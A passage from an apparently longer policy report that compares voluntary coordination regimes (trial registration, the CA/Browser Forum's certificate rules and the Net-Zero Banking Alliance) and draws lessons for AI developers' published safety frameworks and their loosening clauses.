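
Of the 147 trials from 2008 that passed the registration test, 46 had differences between the registered and published outcomes. The auditors could judge the effect of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 of these it produced a statistically significant result. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 articles covering 6,314 studies and estimated that 29 to 37 percent had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Many of those articles did not record whether the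 researchers had disclosed the change, so the estimate may include changes that were openly explained and are not a cause for concern. In the 2024 trials, Nelson and colleagues found that 25 of 135 published primary outcomes conflicted with the register.

The ICMJE's own journals were not strict about the entries either, although their editors had promised to treat entries with missing fields as inadequate. Huić, Marušić and Marušić (2011), in *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, checked 152 trials that these journals published between September 2005 and April 2008. For 59 of them, researchers had originally left the primary-outcome field empty, although in 48 of these cases they had put the information elsewhere in the entry.

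### A duty placed on others

The journals only had to look up entries and occasionally turn down a good article. Researchers filled in the forms and revealed their plans to competitors, and the US government paid for the main register. An AI developer that signs a testing standard, by contrast, must pay for the tests and accept the delays itself. The journals' success is therefore weak evidence that companies will join a coalition that restrains them.

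The journals' registration rule is better evidence for what large customers or cloud providers could do. They might refuse to deal with a developer unless it registered its safety tests before running them, so that it could not hide bad results. Like the journals, they would bear little of the burden. But they would have to be hard to replace, because a developer with many other customers could ignore them. They could also set the terms without the developers' agreement, as journal editors did with authors. Browser makers, by contrast, share a forum with the companies whose security certificates they can reject.

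The journals did much worse when they had to meet a duty themselves. Many had endorsed CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that requires an article to report the outcomes its researchers planned to measure and explain any changes. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, examined all 67 trials published over six weeks in late 2015 by five leading journals, all members of the ICMJE. The team found breaches in 58 trials, counting secondary outcomes as well as primary ones, and sent the journals a correction letter about each.

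The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received, and *The Lancet* published 16 of 20 after an average delay of 150 days. *The New England Journal of Medicine* told the researchers that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

Checking outcomes also takes far more work than checking a date. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours per trial, and two people then reviewed the first person's work. A journal that did this for every trial would be paying for much of the rule's enforcement, which the original plan did not require. A customer of an AI developer could easily confirm that the developer had registered a test, but would need experts, and someone to pay them, to establish that the developer had reported it faithfully.

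## Browsers, certificate authorities and web security rules

Browser makers have power over the companies that issue security certificates to websites, much as medical journals have power over researchers. Researchers had no vote on the journals' registration rule, but browser makers and certificate issuers both belong to a voluntary body, the CA/Browser Forum, and have written minimum rules together since 2011. Issuers twice voted down a proposal to make certificates expire after about a year. Apple imposed that limit anyway in 2020, and in 2025 no issuer voted against a limit of 47 days.

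### What a web certificate does

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser has to encrypt the connection and check that the bank, rather than an impostor, is at the other end. Let's Encrypt's *Ten Years as a Free, Open, and Automated Certificate Authority* (2025) describes a certificate as a small file containing a site's domain name and public key. The browser uses the public key to confirm that the site holds the matching secret key. A certificate authority, or issuer, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain.

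Anyone can sign a file, so the makers of browsers and operating systems keep lists of the issuers they trust. Visitors to a website that uses an unlisted issuer see a warning instead of the site. Public websites therefore have little reason to buy from an issuer that the main browsers reject.

A careless issuer can harm sites that never dealt with it, because browsers generally accept a certificate for any site from any issuer on their trusted list. APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) describes how people obtained certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, for sites they had nothing to do with. Attackers could then intercept connections to services like Gmail. The risk resembles that of the unchecked bag in Heal and Kunreuther's airline model, except that a browser can reject the issuer's certificates.

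### How the Forum makes rules

Under its *Bylaws*, the CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary gathering with no corporate status or regulatory power. Its voting members are certificate issuers and companies whose software relies on certificates, mainly browser makers. An encyclopedia article, *CA/Browser Forum*, counts 54 issuers and 11 software makers in May 2022. The Forum's baseline requirements, adopted in November 2011, set minimum standards for website certificates, such as how long a certificate may last and when an issuer must cancel one within 24 hours. Browser makers require issuers to meet these standards to stay on the trusted lists.

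Any voting member can propose a change if two others endorse it. After at least a week of discussion, each organisation casts one vote on a public mailing list. A proposal needs two-thirds of the issuers' votes and a majority of the browser makers' votes, not counting abstentions. If all votes were counted together, the issuers could outvote the browser makers. Because the members include direct competitors, someone reads out an antitrust statement at the start of face-to-face meetings, reminding them not to discuss prices, customers or planned products.

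A failed vote leaves the shared text unchanged, but a browser maker can still set stricter conditions for its own list.

### Removing Symantec

In 2017 browser makers showed that they would act against even one of the largest certificate issuers, Symantec. In January a post on a public Mozilla discussion list drew attention to questionable Symantec certificates, and Google began to investigate. *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017), a post by Mozilla's Gervase Markham, reproduces Google's statements in full. By March, Google put the number of improperly validated certificates at 30,000 or more, up from an initial 127. It also found that Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates without supervising them properly. Symantec disputed the higher figure and maintained that the 127 had harmed no consumers.

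Symantec's size made it hard to punish. As of January 2015, it had issued more than 30 percent of valid certificates, and its certificates accounted for 42 percent of certificate checks in Mozilla's Firefox browser, though busy sites inflated the second figure. If Google's browser, Chrome, had rejected all of Symantec's certificates at once, users would have seen error messages across the web and might have learned to ignore them. Google also expected that if only one browser rejected a site, users would blame the browser.

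Google therefore decided to remove Symantec in stages. Chrome would start rejecting the company's oldest certificates in April 2018 and all the others from its old systems in October 2018. Markham had wanted the first stage to begin in December 2017, but that would have made Firefox the first browser to stop working with the affected sites. He proposed accepting Google's date unless Mozilla decided otherwise by the end of July.

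Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, according to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). The baseline requirements carried no fines, but breaking them had contributed to a leading issuer losing its place in the market.

### Public logs

Outsiders can enforce rules more easily if they can see what issuers do. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, an issuer submits each new certificate to a public log and receives a signed receipt. Google's *Certificate Transparency* explains that site owners can then look for certificates they never authorised, and browser makers can check whether issuers follow the rules.

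Google made logging compulsory through Chrome's policy. It began in January 2015 with "extended validation" certificates, for which the issuer also verifies the organisation behind the site. If an issuer failed to log one, the certificate lost its special status but still worked. In June 2016 Google extended the requirement to all new Symantec certificates, and this time Chrome rejected any that Symantec had not logged properly. After 30 April 2018, the rule covered new certificates from every issuer. SecurityWeek (2018) reported that Google had originally planned this last step for October 2017.

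The logs resemble the clinical trial registers, but enforcement takes less effort because Chrome automatically checks for evidence of logging and rejects certificates without it.

### The votes on certificate lifetimes

A certificate can remain valid after the facts it certifies have changed. If a company sells its domain name, for example, it may still have a valid certificate and could use it to impersonate the site. Issuers can cancel certificates early, but browsers do not always detect the cancellation. Long lifetimes also delay technical fixes. Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) reports that removing certificates that relied on SHA-1, an outdated cryptographic method, took three years because some were valid for that long.

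Shorter lifetimes mean more work for website owners, who have to replace their certificates more often. Four of the Forum's votes on the question show how the issuers' position changed:

| Year | Proposed maximum | Issuers: for, against, abstaining | Browser makers: for, against, abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 398 days | 1, 24, 3 | 2, 2, 1 | Failed |
| 2019 | 398 days | 11, 20, 2 | 7, 0, 0 | Failed |
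| 2020 | 398 days, along with other browser rules | 15, 4, 1 | 5, 0, 1 | Passed |
| 2025 | 47 days by 2029 | 25, 0, 5 | 4, 0, 0 | Passed |

Google proposed the 2017 change, which would have replaced a limit of 39 months. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017) records only one issuer in favour, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that provides free certificates. Google had warned that if the vote failed, browser makers would write such limits into their own conditions. In *Ballot 185 (Revised)*, Alden (2017) cast the issuer Comodo's vote against the change and asked whether Google would impose the limit whatever the result. The following month, members voted for a compromise of 825 days.

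Google tried again in 2019, and every browser maker that voted supported the proposal. Under the existing rules, an issuer could rely on a check for 825 days and then issue a certificate valid for another 825, so a mistake might last four and a half years. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), the proposal would cut this to a little over two years. Excluding abstentions, only 35 percent of the issuers that voted supported it, and it needed two-thirds.

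Bailey (2019), in *Ballot SC22*, explained why the certificate issuer Entrust Datacard voted no. Entrust, DigiCert and GoDaddy had surveyed their customers, and 82 percent of the 3,850 organisations that replied were opposed. At least 70 percent of those replying to DigiCert and Entrust did not automate certificate replacement at all. Some said that automation was impossible on their systems or was itself a security risk. The surveys were evidence of a real burden, but they left out the customers of Let's Encrypt, which built its service around automation.

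### Apple acts alone

In February 2020 Apple told a Forum meeting in Bratislava that it would enforce the 398-day limit itself, for certificates issued from 1 September. The CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (2020) record that Google supported the move. Coclin (2020), in *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F*, clarified that Apple would treat longer certificates as a policy violation and could remove the issuer from its list.

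Apple's browser, Safari, had only about 18 percent of the market, but Helme (2020), in *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*, considered that enough to make Apple's one-year limit on certificates effective. Website owners want their certificates to work for everyone. An online shop that takes $1,000 a day, 18 percent of it through Safari, would lose $180 a day if Safari blocked it. All it would gain from a longer certificate is not having to replace it every year. Issuers therefore had little reason to keep selling longer certificates, even though other browsers still accepted them. A quarter of the popular websites Helme surveyed had certificates that exceeded the new limit.

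By July, every issuer on Mozilla's list had told Mozilla that it intended to comply by September, and Mozilla planned to adopt the limit whether or not the CA/Browser Forum did. That month the Forum voted on adding the limit to the baseline requirements, together with other rules that browser makers had already introduced. A reason given in *Ballot SC031* (2020) is that when each browser maker had its own rules, issuers had to work out the strictest combination, and independent auditors did not necessarily check the extra rules.

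Seven issuers that had opposed the 398-day limit on certificates in 2019 voted for the 2020 package that included it. They had not necessarily changed their minds, since voting no could no longer preserve two-year certificates and the package contained other rules they may have wanted. In *VOTING BEGINS*, Zacharopoulos (2020) voted yes for the issuer HARICA but still called the limit controversial.

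The browser makers did not remove an issuer for every breach. After the limit took effect, GoDaddy issued some certificates that exceeded it. Sleevi reported the breach in *GoDaddy*, on Mozilla's public tracking site, and Mozilla later closed the case as resolved.

### Why nobody voted against 47 days

Apple's 2025 proposal, which Google, Mozilla and the issuer Sectigo endorsed, reduced the maximum lifetime of web certificates in steps. As *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) sets out, the limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. By then, issuers will also have to recheck who controls a domain after 10 days. A mistake about who controls a domain could once have lasted 1,650 days, but should then last at most 57.

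The votes in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) show that only some earlier opponents switched to support. Of the 20 issuers that voted no in 2019, six voted yes in 2025 and three, including Entrust, abstained. The other 11 do not appear in the 2025 results, in some cases perhaps because the company had changed its name or owner.

Issuers had also learned in 2020 that defeating a proposal might not stop it. But the browser makers had made this one easier to accept. Writing for DigiCert, Davidson (2025) says in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days* that the proposal went through several versions and took account of comments from issuers and their customers. The final discussion lasted about two months, the last reduction was four years away, and the text allowed for changes if serious problems appeared. Helme was disappointed that the dates were later than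 in the first version.

Issuers could also now sell automated certificate replacement, so a limit on certificate lifetimes that had once threatened to annoy their customers could bring in business. An organisation has to replace each 47-day certificate about eight times a year, which is impractical by hand if it has hundreds of them. Sectigo's *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates to 47 day maximum* announces the result and promotes the company's automated replacement service.

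AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes the Taiwanese issuer TWCA, which abstained because it considered the final step too drastic. TWCA feared that site operators who couldn't automate would give up encryption, since browsers warn visitors more gently about an unencrypted site than about an expired certificate.

### Free certificates and the spread of encryption

Let's Encrypt did much to make automation normal. Before it opened in 2015, getting a certificate was usually a complicated manual process and often expensive. Let's Encrypt made certificates free and helped develop a standard way for servers to request and replace them automatically. According to *10 years* (2025), a history by its parent organisation, ISRG, Let's Encrypt issued its millionth certificate in March 2016 and was often issuing ten million a day by late 2025.

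Encrypted traffic grew quickly over the same period. Google reports that the share of Chrome page visits that used encryption rose from 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020, then levelled off. Willison (2025) cites lower figures for Firefox, with an increase from 39 percent at the start of 2016 to about 80 percent in late 2025.

Neither set of figures isolates the effect of free certificates. Aas (2025) says in *A Note from our Executive Director* that Let's Encrypt served more than 700 million websites but can't claim all the credit. Still, it removed two of the main obstacles to encryption, the fee and the labour, which also weakened the case against short certificate lifetimes. An organiser of a safety coalition could similarly fund free testing tools before asking members to test more often.

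### Gatekeepers inside the coalition

The browser makers could have set all their rules alone, as the journal editors did, but by working with issuers they learned which deadlines were practical. In 2019, for example, Google delayed its proposed start date by a month because some customers make no changes to their systems until the end of February. Issuers had a reason to follow the rules because the browser makers controlled the trusted lists.

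Issuers that disliked the result could not easily form a rival group the way the UNIX makers did, because a rival group could not make browsers accept its members' certificates. The CA/Browser Forum has therefore survived some bitter disputes. In July 2026, its *Ballot SC102* (2026) passed with the support of all 19 issuers and both browser makers that voted.

An AI coalition could copy this arrangement by giving cloud providers or large customers their own group of votes. But they might be more reluctant than browser makers to exclude anyone. When a browser rejects an issuer, the affected websites can buy certificates elsewhere and the browser maker loses little. A cloud provider that cut off an AI developer would lose a major customer and perhaps damage a company it had invested in.

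### Private rule by a few companies

The Forum's history supports critics' complaint that a few large companies govern web security. Their decisions create work for millions of website owners, who can join the Forum's discussions but have no vote. Certificate issuers can block a proposal, but that power proved weak once Apple decided to act alone. Zhang (2017), in *CFCA votes “NO” on Ballot 185*, had already objected that browser makers could reasonably add to the shared rules but should not override them.

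Browser makers reply that they have to protect their users. Google argued in its 2019 proposal that issuers left users and browsers to deal with the consequences of poor practice. A veto for issuers would let companies that sell certificates decide how much risk other people had to accept. Mozilla also discusses its decisions about issuers in public, though Google noted in 2017 that Apple and Microsoft did not announce theirs beforehand.

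This is a good defence of a browser maker's right to reject an issuer it does not trust. It is less convincing as a defence of a particular expiry limit, which makes users safer but burdens website owners. Bailey complained in 2019 that nobody had produced a full security analysis showing that the change was worthwhile, and that supporters had dismissed or even ridiculed website owners' comments. He proposed a committee of browser makers, issuers, website owners and others to decide whether and when to shorten certificate lifetimes. The committee would have given website owners a say, but Apple could still have ignored its conclusions.

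## The rise and closure of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance promised to bring the greenhouse gas emissions of the businesses they finance to net zero by 2050, meaning that removals would balance any remaining emissions. The alliance began with 43 banks in April 2021, had almost 150 in 2024 and closed in October 2025. A bank that left gave up little except being listed as a member, whereas a certificate issuer that left the CA/Browser Forum would still have to follow the browser makers' rules to keep its customers.

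### What members promised

UNEP FI, the finance initiative of the UN Environment Programme, launched the alliance on the eve of a climate summit hosted by President Biden. The alliance was part of a larger network, the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, which also included groups for insurers and asset managers. Mark Carney, a former governor of the Bank of England, chaired the network.

Under the terms UNEP FI published, each bank had 18 months to set emissions targets for 2030 and 2050, starting with the most polluting sectors it financed. Within 36 months, its targets had to cover all or most of nine sectors, including coal, oil and gas, steel and agriculture. The targets had to be consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5 degrees. Each bank also had to publish its emissions every year and report progress against a plan.

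*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) ranks the alliance's requirements among the strictest climate rules for banks, partly because members had to have an outside body check their targets within four years. But the paper found no clear penalty for a bank that missed its targets, though the alliance could remove a bank for failing to report.

### Growth before the Glasgow summit

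The founding banks came from 23 countries and held $28.5 trillion in assets, according to UNFCCC's *New Financial Alliance for Net Zero Emissions Launches* (2021). Later figures come from UNEP FI (2021) for July, Utility Dive for early October, and UNEP FI for the Glasgow summit and 2024.

| Date | Banks | Total assets | Share of world banking assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 53 | $37 trillion | Almost 25% |
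| Early October 2021 | 61 | $39 trillion | About 25% |
| November 2021 | 92 | $66 trillion | Over 43% |
| 2024 | 145 | $74 trillion | 41% |

The alliance gained 31 banks and $27 trillion in the few weeks before COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow. Over the next three years it gained a net 53 banks but only $8 trillion, which suggests that most later members were much smaller.

In December 2020 the summit's British president, Sharma (2020), gave banks a deadline in *Call to CEOs of Private Financial Institutions*, which urged finance companies to make commitments before the summit opened. When the alliance launched, the American environmental group Sierra Club (2021) called it disappointing that JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs had not joined Morgan Stanley, Citi and Bank of America.

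Investors also put pressure on banks. ShareAction's *$4.2tn investors call on leading banks to strengthen climate ambitions before COP26* describes a July 2021 letter in which 115 investors asked more than 60 banks, including JPMorgan, for climate targets before the banks' 2022 annual meetings. The letter warned that the response might affect how the investors voted there. Martin reports in *COP26* that 44 banks replied and 19 promised new targets. Joining the alliance was a quick way for a bank to show willingness, though it was not enough to satisfy the investors, who wanted more than the alliance required.

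JPMorgan joined in early October. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Joins Net-Zero Bank Alliance With Emissions Pledge* quotes a comment that the bank was "clearly feeling the pressure to join its peers". Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs signed the same month. Because six of Canada's largest banks joined together on 15 October (BMO's *Six of Canada's Largest Banks Join United-Nations-convened Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, 2021), none of them had to go first. By the summit, the alliance included the ten largest banks in Europe and the ten largest in North America.

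For *Banks retreat from climate change commitments*, Levy and Kaplan (2025) interviewed more than 80 executives from financial institutions, activist groups and oil and gas companies. They concluded that most of the later joiners signed up because of pressure from peers, investors, activists, regulators and even executives' families, rather than concern about the financial risks of climate change. Many interviewees had also thought at the time that regulation and new technology made a low-carbon economy inevitable.

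Members seemed to gain some standing. Sastry and her co-authors found that members' environmental, social and governance ratings rose by about 0.6 of a notch, where a full notch is the step from AA to AAA. This calculation included only members, so a general rise in banks' ratings could explain part of the gain.

### Whether members changed their lending

UNEP FI reported in 2024 that 97 percent of the 122 member banks whose first targets were due had set them. Sastry and her co-authors examined whether the banks' lending had also changed.

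The study used a European Central Bank register that covers nearly all lending to companies in the euro area above €25,000 per borrower. It followed 331 banking groups from 2018 to 2023, including 34 that had joined the alliance. Before the alliance existed, future members had average assets of €446 billion, against about €30 billion for the others. Mining, which in these data includes oil and gas extraction, made up 1.39 percent of future members' worldwide lending and 0.47 percent of other banks'. As with Responsible Care, the companies most exposed to criticism were the most eager to join.

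A bank's loans to steelmakers may shrink simply because steelmakers want to borrow less. The researchers therefore compared a member's and a non-member's loans to the same company. Suppose a steelmaker owes each bank €100 million, and both loans fall to €90 million after the member sets a target for steel. The steelmaker probably needed less money, and the target made no difference. If the member's loan fell to €80 million instead, the target might explain the extra €10 million. But the member might also be lending less to everyone, so the researchers subtracted any similar gap for companies outside the targeted sectors.

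They found no sign that members had cut lending to targeted sectors. They estimated an increase of about 1 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and ruled out a cut of more than 2.7 percent. Using separate data on worldwide lending, they also ruled out a cut of more than about 4 percent in mining loans. Members did not charge companies in targeted sectors noticeably higher interest, nor did they finance renewable power any faster than other banks. Their borrowers were no more likely to set emissions targets.

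In an earlier version of the study, Sastry and colleagues reported that lenders reduced credit to targeted sectors, but that members' lending changed no differently from other banks'. Without that comparison, a general trend could have been mistaken for an effect of the alliance.

The evidence on borrowers' emissions is weaker. It covers 844 companies and does not rule out a reduction of 7 or 8 percent. The data also end in 2023, when many members had only recently set targets for 2030. If the alliance led other banks to lend less to polluters too, a comparison with those banks would miss the effect. These limitations do not show that members changed their lending, and most of the adoption up to 2023 looks symbolic.

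Banks that did act could lose business. Levy and Kaplan report that when some European banks sharply cut lending to fossil fuel companies, the borrowers went to other banks and private lenders. This matches the version of the ten-developer example in which outsiders profit from members' restraint, and the alliance had no way to penalise those outsiders.

### Pressure from Texas

A 2021 Texas law barred state and local governments from contracts worth $100,000 or more with companies that "boycott" the fossil fuel industry. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, also had to approve most public bond issues, which large banks earn fees for arranging. Texas used its control over these contracts and bond issues against the coalition.

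Some American banks had already threatened to leave the alliance in September 2022. Race to Zero, the UN campaign that accredited the alliance's pledges, had set strict rules on phasing out fossil fuels, and Sastry and colleagues link the threat to these rules and to legal worries. The alliance had dropped the rules by February 2023, which frustrated one member, the Dutch bank Triodos.

The alliance's sister groups did worse. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025) reports that Vanguard, the world's second-largest asset manager, left the asset managers' group in 2022, and that many insurers left theirs in 2023 when Republican officials threatened litigation.

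In October 2023 Paxton began reviewing Wells Fargo, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan, Barclays and other members of the alliance. According to The Bond Buyer's *JP Morgan joins exodus from climate group*, his office banned Barclays from government business in January 2024 because the bank would not answer questions about its policies. Some American politicians also alleged that membership broke antitrust law. AI developers would risk the same accusation if they agreed to slow down together.

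### From the American exits to the closure

The six largest American banks all left the alliance in the nine weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024. Goldman Sachs left first, in early December, according to American Banker's *JPMorgan becomes the last big U.S. bank to quit climate-banking group*. Wells Fargo left on 20 December, and Citigroup and Bank of America followed at the end of the month. Texas Scorecard reports that Morgan Stanley left on 2 January 2025 and JPMorgan on 7 January.

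Bloomberg's *Wall Street Banks Cleared by Texas AG After Leaving NZBA* (2025) reports that Paxton dropped his threat to exclude the banks from Texas bond deals once they left the alliance, although he continued to review two of them over their firearms policies.

Only three American banks, all small, were still members, compared with about 80 European banks. The six Canadian banks that had joined together in 2021 then left in January.

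In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the rules. Sustainable Investor reports that the alliance began to accept a wider range of routes to net zero as consistent with the Paris climate agreement. Three of the largest European banks, all founding members, still left. HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August.

The alliance suspended its activities on 27 August and asked members to vote on replacing it with guidance that any bank could use. Members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October, as Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reported.

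### How each exit made the next one cheaper

The first bank to leave a climate alliance attracts most of the criticism, and later exits attract little. Suppose an alliance has six banks. The first to leave would suffer 6 units of harm from bad publicity, and each exit reduces that harm by 1 unit for the next bank to leave. Staying causes political harm of 5.5 units for the most exposed bank, 4.5 for the next, and so on down to 0.5. No bank leaves, because even the most exposed one would suffer 6 units of harm to avoid 5.5.

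Now an election raises the political cost by 1 for every bank. The most exposed bank leaves, because it loses 6 but saves 6.5. The second bank can then leave at a loss of 5 and save 5.5, and so on until the sixth loses 1 and saves 1.5. Each exit triggers the next, as in Granovetter's riot, except that members are leaving rather than joining. If the election had raised the cost by only 0.4, all six would have stayed, and an observer might have thought the alliance was secure.

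The numbers are invented, but the pressures that had led banks to join the alliance did weaken or reverse. Banks had joined partly to avoid standing out from their peers, but after December 2024 an American bank stood out by staying. Activists had criticised banks outside the alliance in 2021, but managers told Levy and Kaplan that activists later accused members of hypocrisy for continuing to lend to fossil fuel companies, so membership was starting to hurt banks instead of helping them.

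The alliance also had no valuable benefit to withhold from banks that left, whereas a nuclear operator that left INPO would have risked its insurance. Carney's network had announced at the end of 2024 that its guidance would be open to all financial firms, so a bank that left could still use much of the same advice. JPMorgan said it would keep working with the network after leaving the alliance.

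Barclays may have left largely because other banks did. Texas banned it from government business in January 2024, but it stayed in the alliance for another 19 months and left only after the big American banks and HSBC had gone.

### Whether cost or politics ended it

Levy and Kaplan think politics was only a minor reason the banks left. They say fossil fuels remained too profitable to give up, and the alliance's requirements became more expensive as they grew stricter. Borrowers objected to demands for more detailed plans and for data on the emissions of their own suppliers and customers. Major banks' lending to oil and gas companies reached a three-year high of $869 billion in 2024.

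The timing does not fit this explanation well, at least for the American banks. Fossil fuels became more lucrative after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the alliance kept growing for more than two years. The big American banks left only after the election, while most European members, who had made the same promises, stayed. Members had probably not lost much business to their promises by 2023 either, since the lending study found that they were lending much as other banks did.

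Sierra Club (2025) pointed out that all six American banks still had their own net-zero commitments when they left the alliance. If those commitments had been the main burden, the banks would probably have dropped them as well. However, a bank can quietly ignore its own target more easily than one with an alliance's deadlines attached, so some of them may have wanted to escape the rules without admitting it.

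Wells Fargo abandoned its targets a few months later. According to the Alabama Attorney General (2025), his office and those of 17 other states then ended an investigation of the bank. ESG Dive reported that Arkansas's attorney general threatened to reopen it if Wells Fargo reversed its decision, so cost alone can't explain even this decision.

The burden of membership better explains the alliance's weakness before the election. Banks had threatened to leave over stricter rules in 2022, and stayed once the rules were relaxed. They were willing to belong as long as membership improved their reputation and required little change in their lending. When American politicians made membership a liability, the banks had few other reasons to stay.

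The European exits are harder to interpret because their timing doesn't show which motive drove them. They came after the rules had been loosened, which makes cost less likely to be the main cause. HSBC, Barclays and UBS also had American business to protect and had just seen their largest American competitors leave.

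## Safety frameworks at AI developers, from one company to law

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had one set of rules for its member banks and closed when too many of them left. Published safety frameworks spread among AI developers without an alliance. Each company wrote its own rules for testing models for severe risks, and governments later turned the practice into law. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025. The practice has survived, although Anthropic has since dropped the strictest promise in its framework.

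### Anthropic's first policy

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, as it recounts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic called its version the Responsible Scaling Policy and built it from if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. In the policy's original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the safeguards fall behind.

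Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped the policy would make its own staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It had also hoped that other developers would introduce similar policies in a "race to the top", and that these policies might then become voluntary industry standards or inform legislation.

The plan's second stage depended on the first. Anthropic expected that some later safeguards, such as protecting a model against government spies, would be difficult or impossible for one company alone. It left the safety levels that required them largely undefined and hoped that governments and competitors would be ready to act together by the time the safeguards were needed. Going first was therefore fairly easy in 2023, because the most demanding promises concerned models that nobody had built yet.

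### From three companies to twelve

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework later in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026). In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a framework. They signed together, so none had to go first, as with the six Canadian banks that joined their alliance on one day. Four more companies signed later.

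*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the commitments among the least demanding of the nine sets of rules and proposals it compares. It suggests that this reflects negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the other eight. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The remaining six had published nothing comparable: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. These six had broken or postponed a public promise and faced no formal penalty.

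The total had not grown by early 2026, when Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted Anthropic and eleven others. But companies have kept revising their frameworks, and METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's as version 3.4.

### What the frameworks share

METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. In the table, "full-strength testing" means a stated intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their capabilities.

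| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 | None |
| Oversight of the company's compliance | 12 | None |
| Plans to update the framework | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
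| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full-strength testing | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Only six companies included all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The least adopted elements are those most likely to delay a product. A company can easily promise to review its framework from time to time, but it could lose its place in the market by promising to halt development.

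The comparison records whether a framework contains an element, but the strength of the wording varies a lot. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Meta promises to stop development if it cannot reduce a critical risk. Amazon says its developers will apply "appropriate safeguards", while xAI describes procedures that it "may utilize".

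The frameworks also cover different risks. Most cover biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon also cover the risk that AI will speed up AI research, but Meta and G42 do not list it. Cohere's framework deals with malware, child sexual exploitation and unlawful discrimination, which are different in kind from the catastrophes the other frameworks address.

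Even where two companies cover the same risk, they may measure it differently. OpenAI measures how much a model would help a novice make a known biological weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Suppose those tools gave the novice a 1 percent chance of success, a competitor's current model gives 5 percent, and a new model would give 6 percent. The new model adds 5 percentage points by OpenAI's measure, but only 1 when compared with the competitor's model. If every developer compared new models only with those already on the market, they could keep releasing slightly more dangerous models and report a small increase each time.

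### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's pledge to pause always had an exception. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, trace how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The AI Downside reports that OpenAI has also added a clause that lets it lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model first.

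Such clauses work like a pledge that lapses when too few others take part. This is reasonable if one company's restraint achieves little while its rivals carry on, but everyone needs to be able to see whether the condition for lapsing has been met. Under these clauses, each company decides for itself whether a competitor's safeguards are good enough, and it stands to gain by deciding that they are not.

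### Grades from outside

Anyone can check whether a company has a safety framework, but finding out whether the company follows it takes more work. Three organisations have tried to grade developers on their practices.

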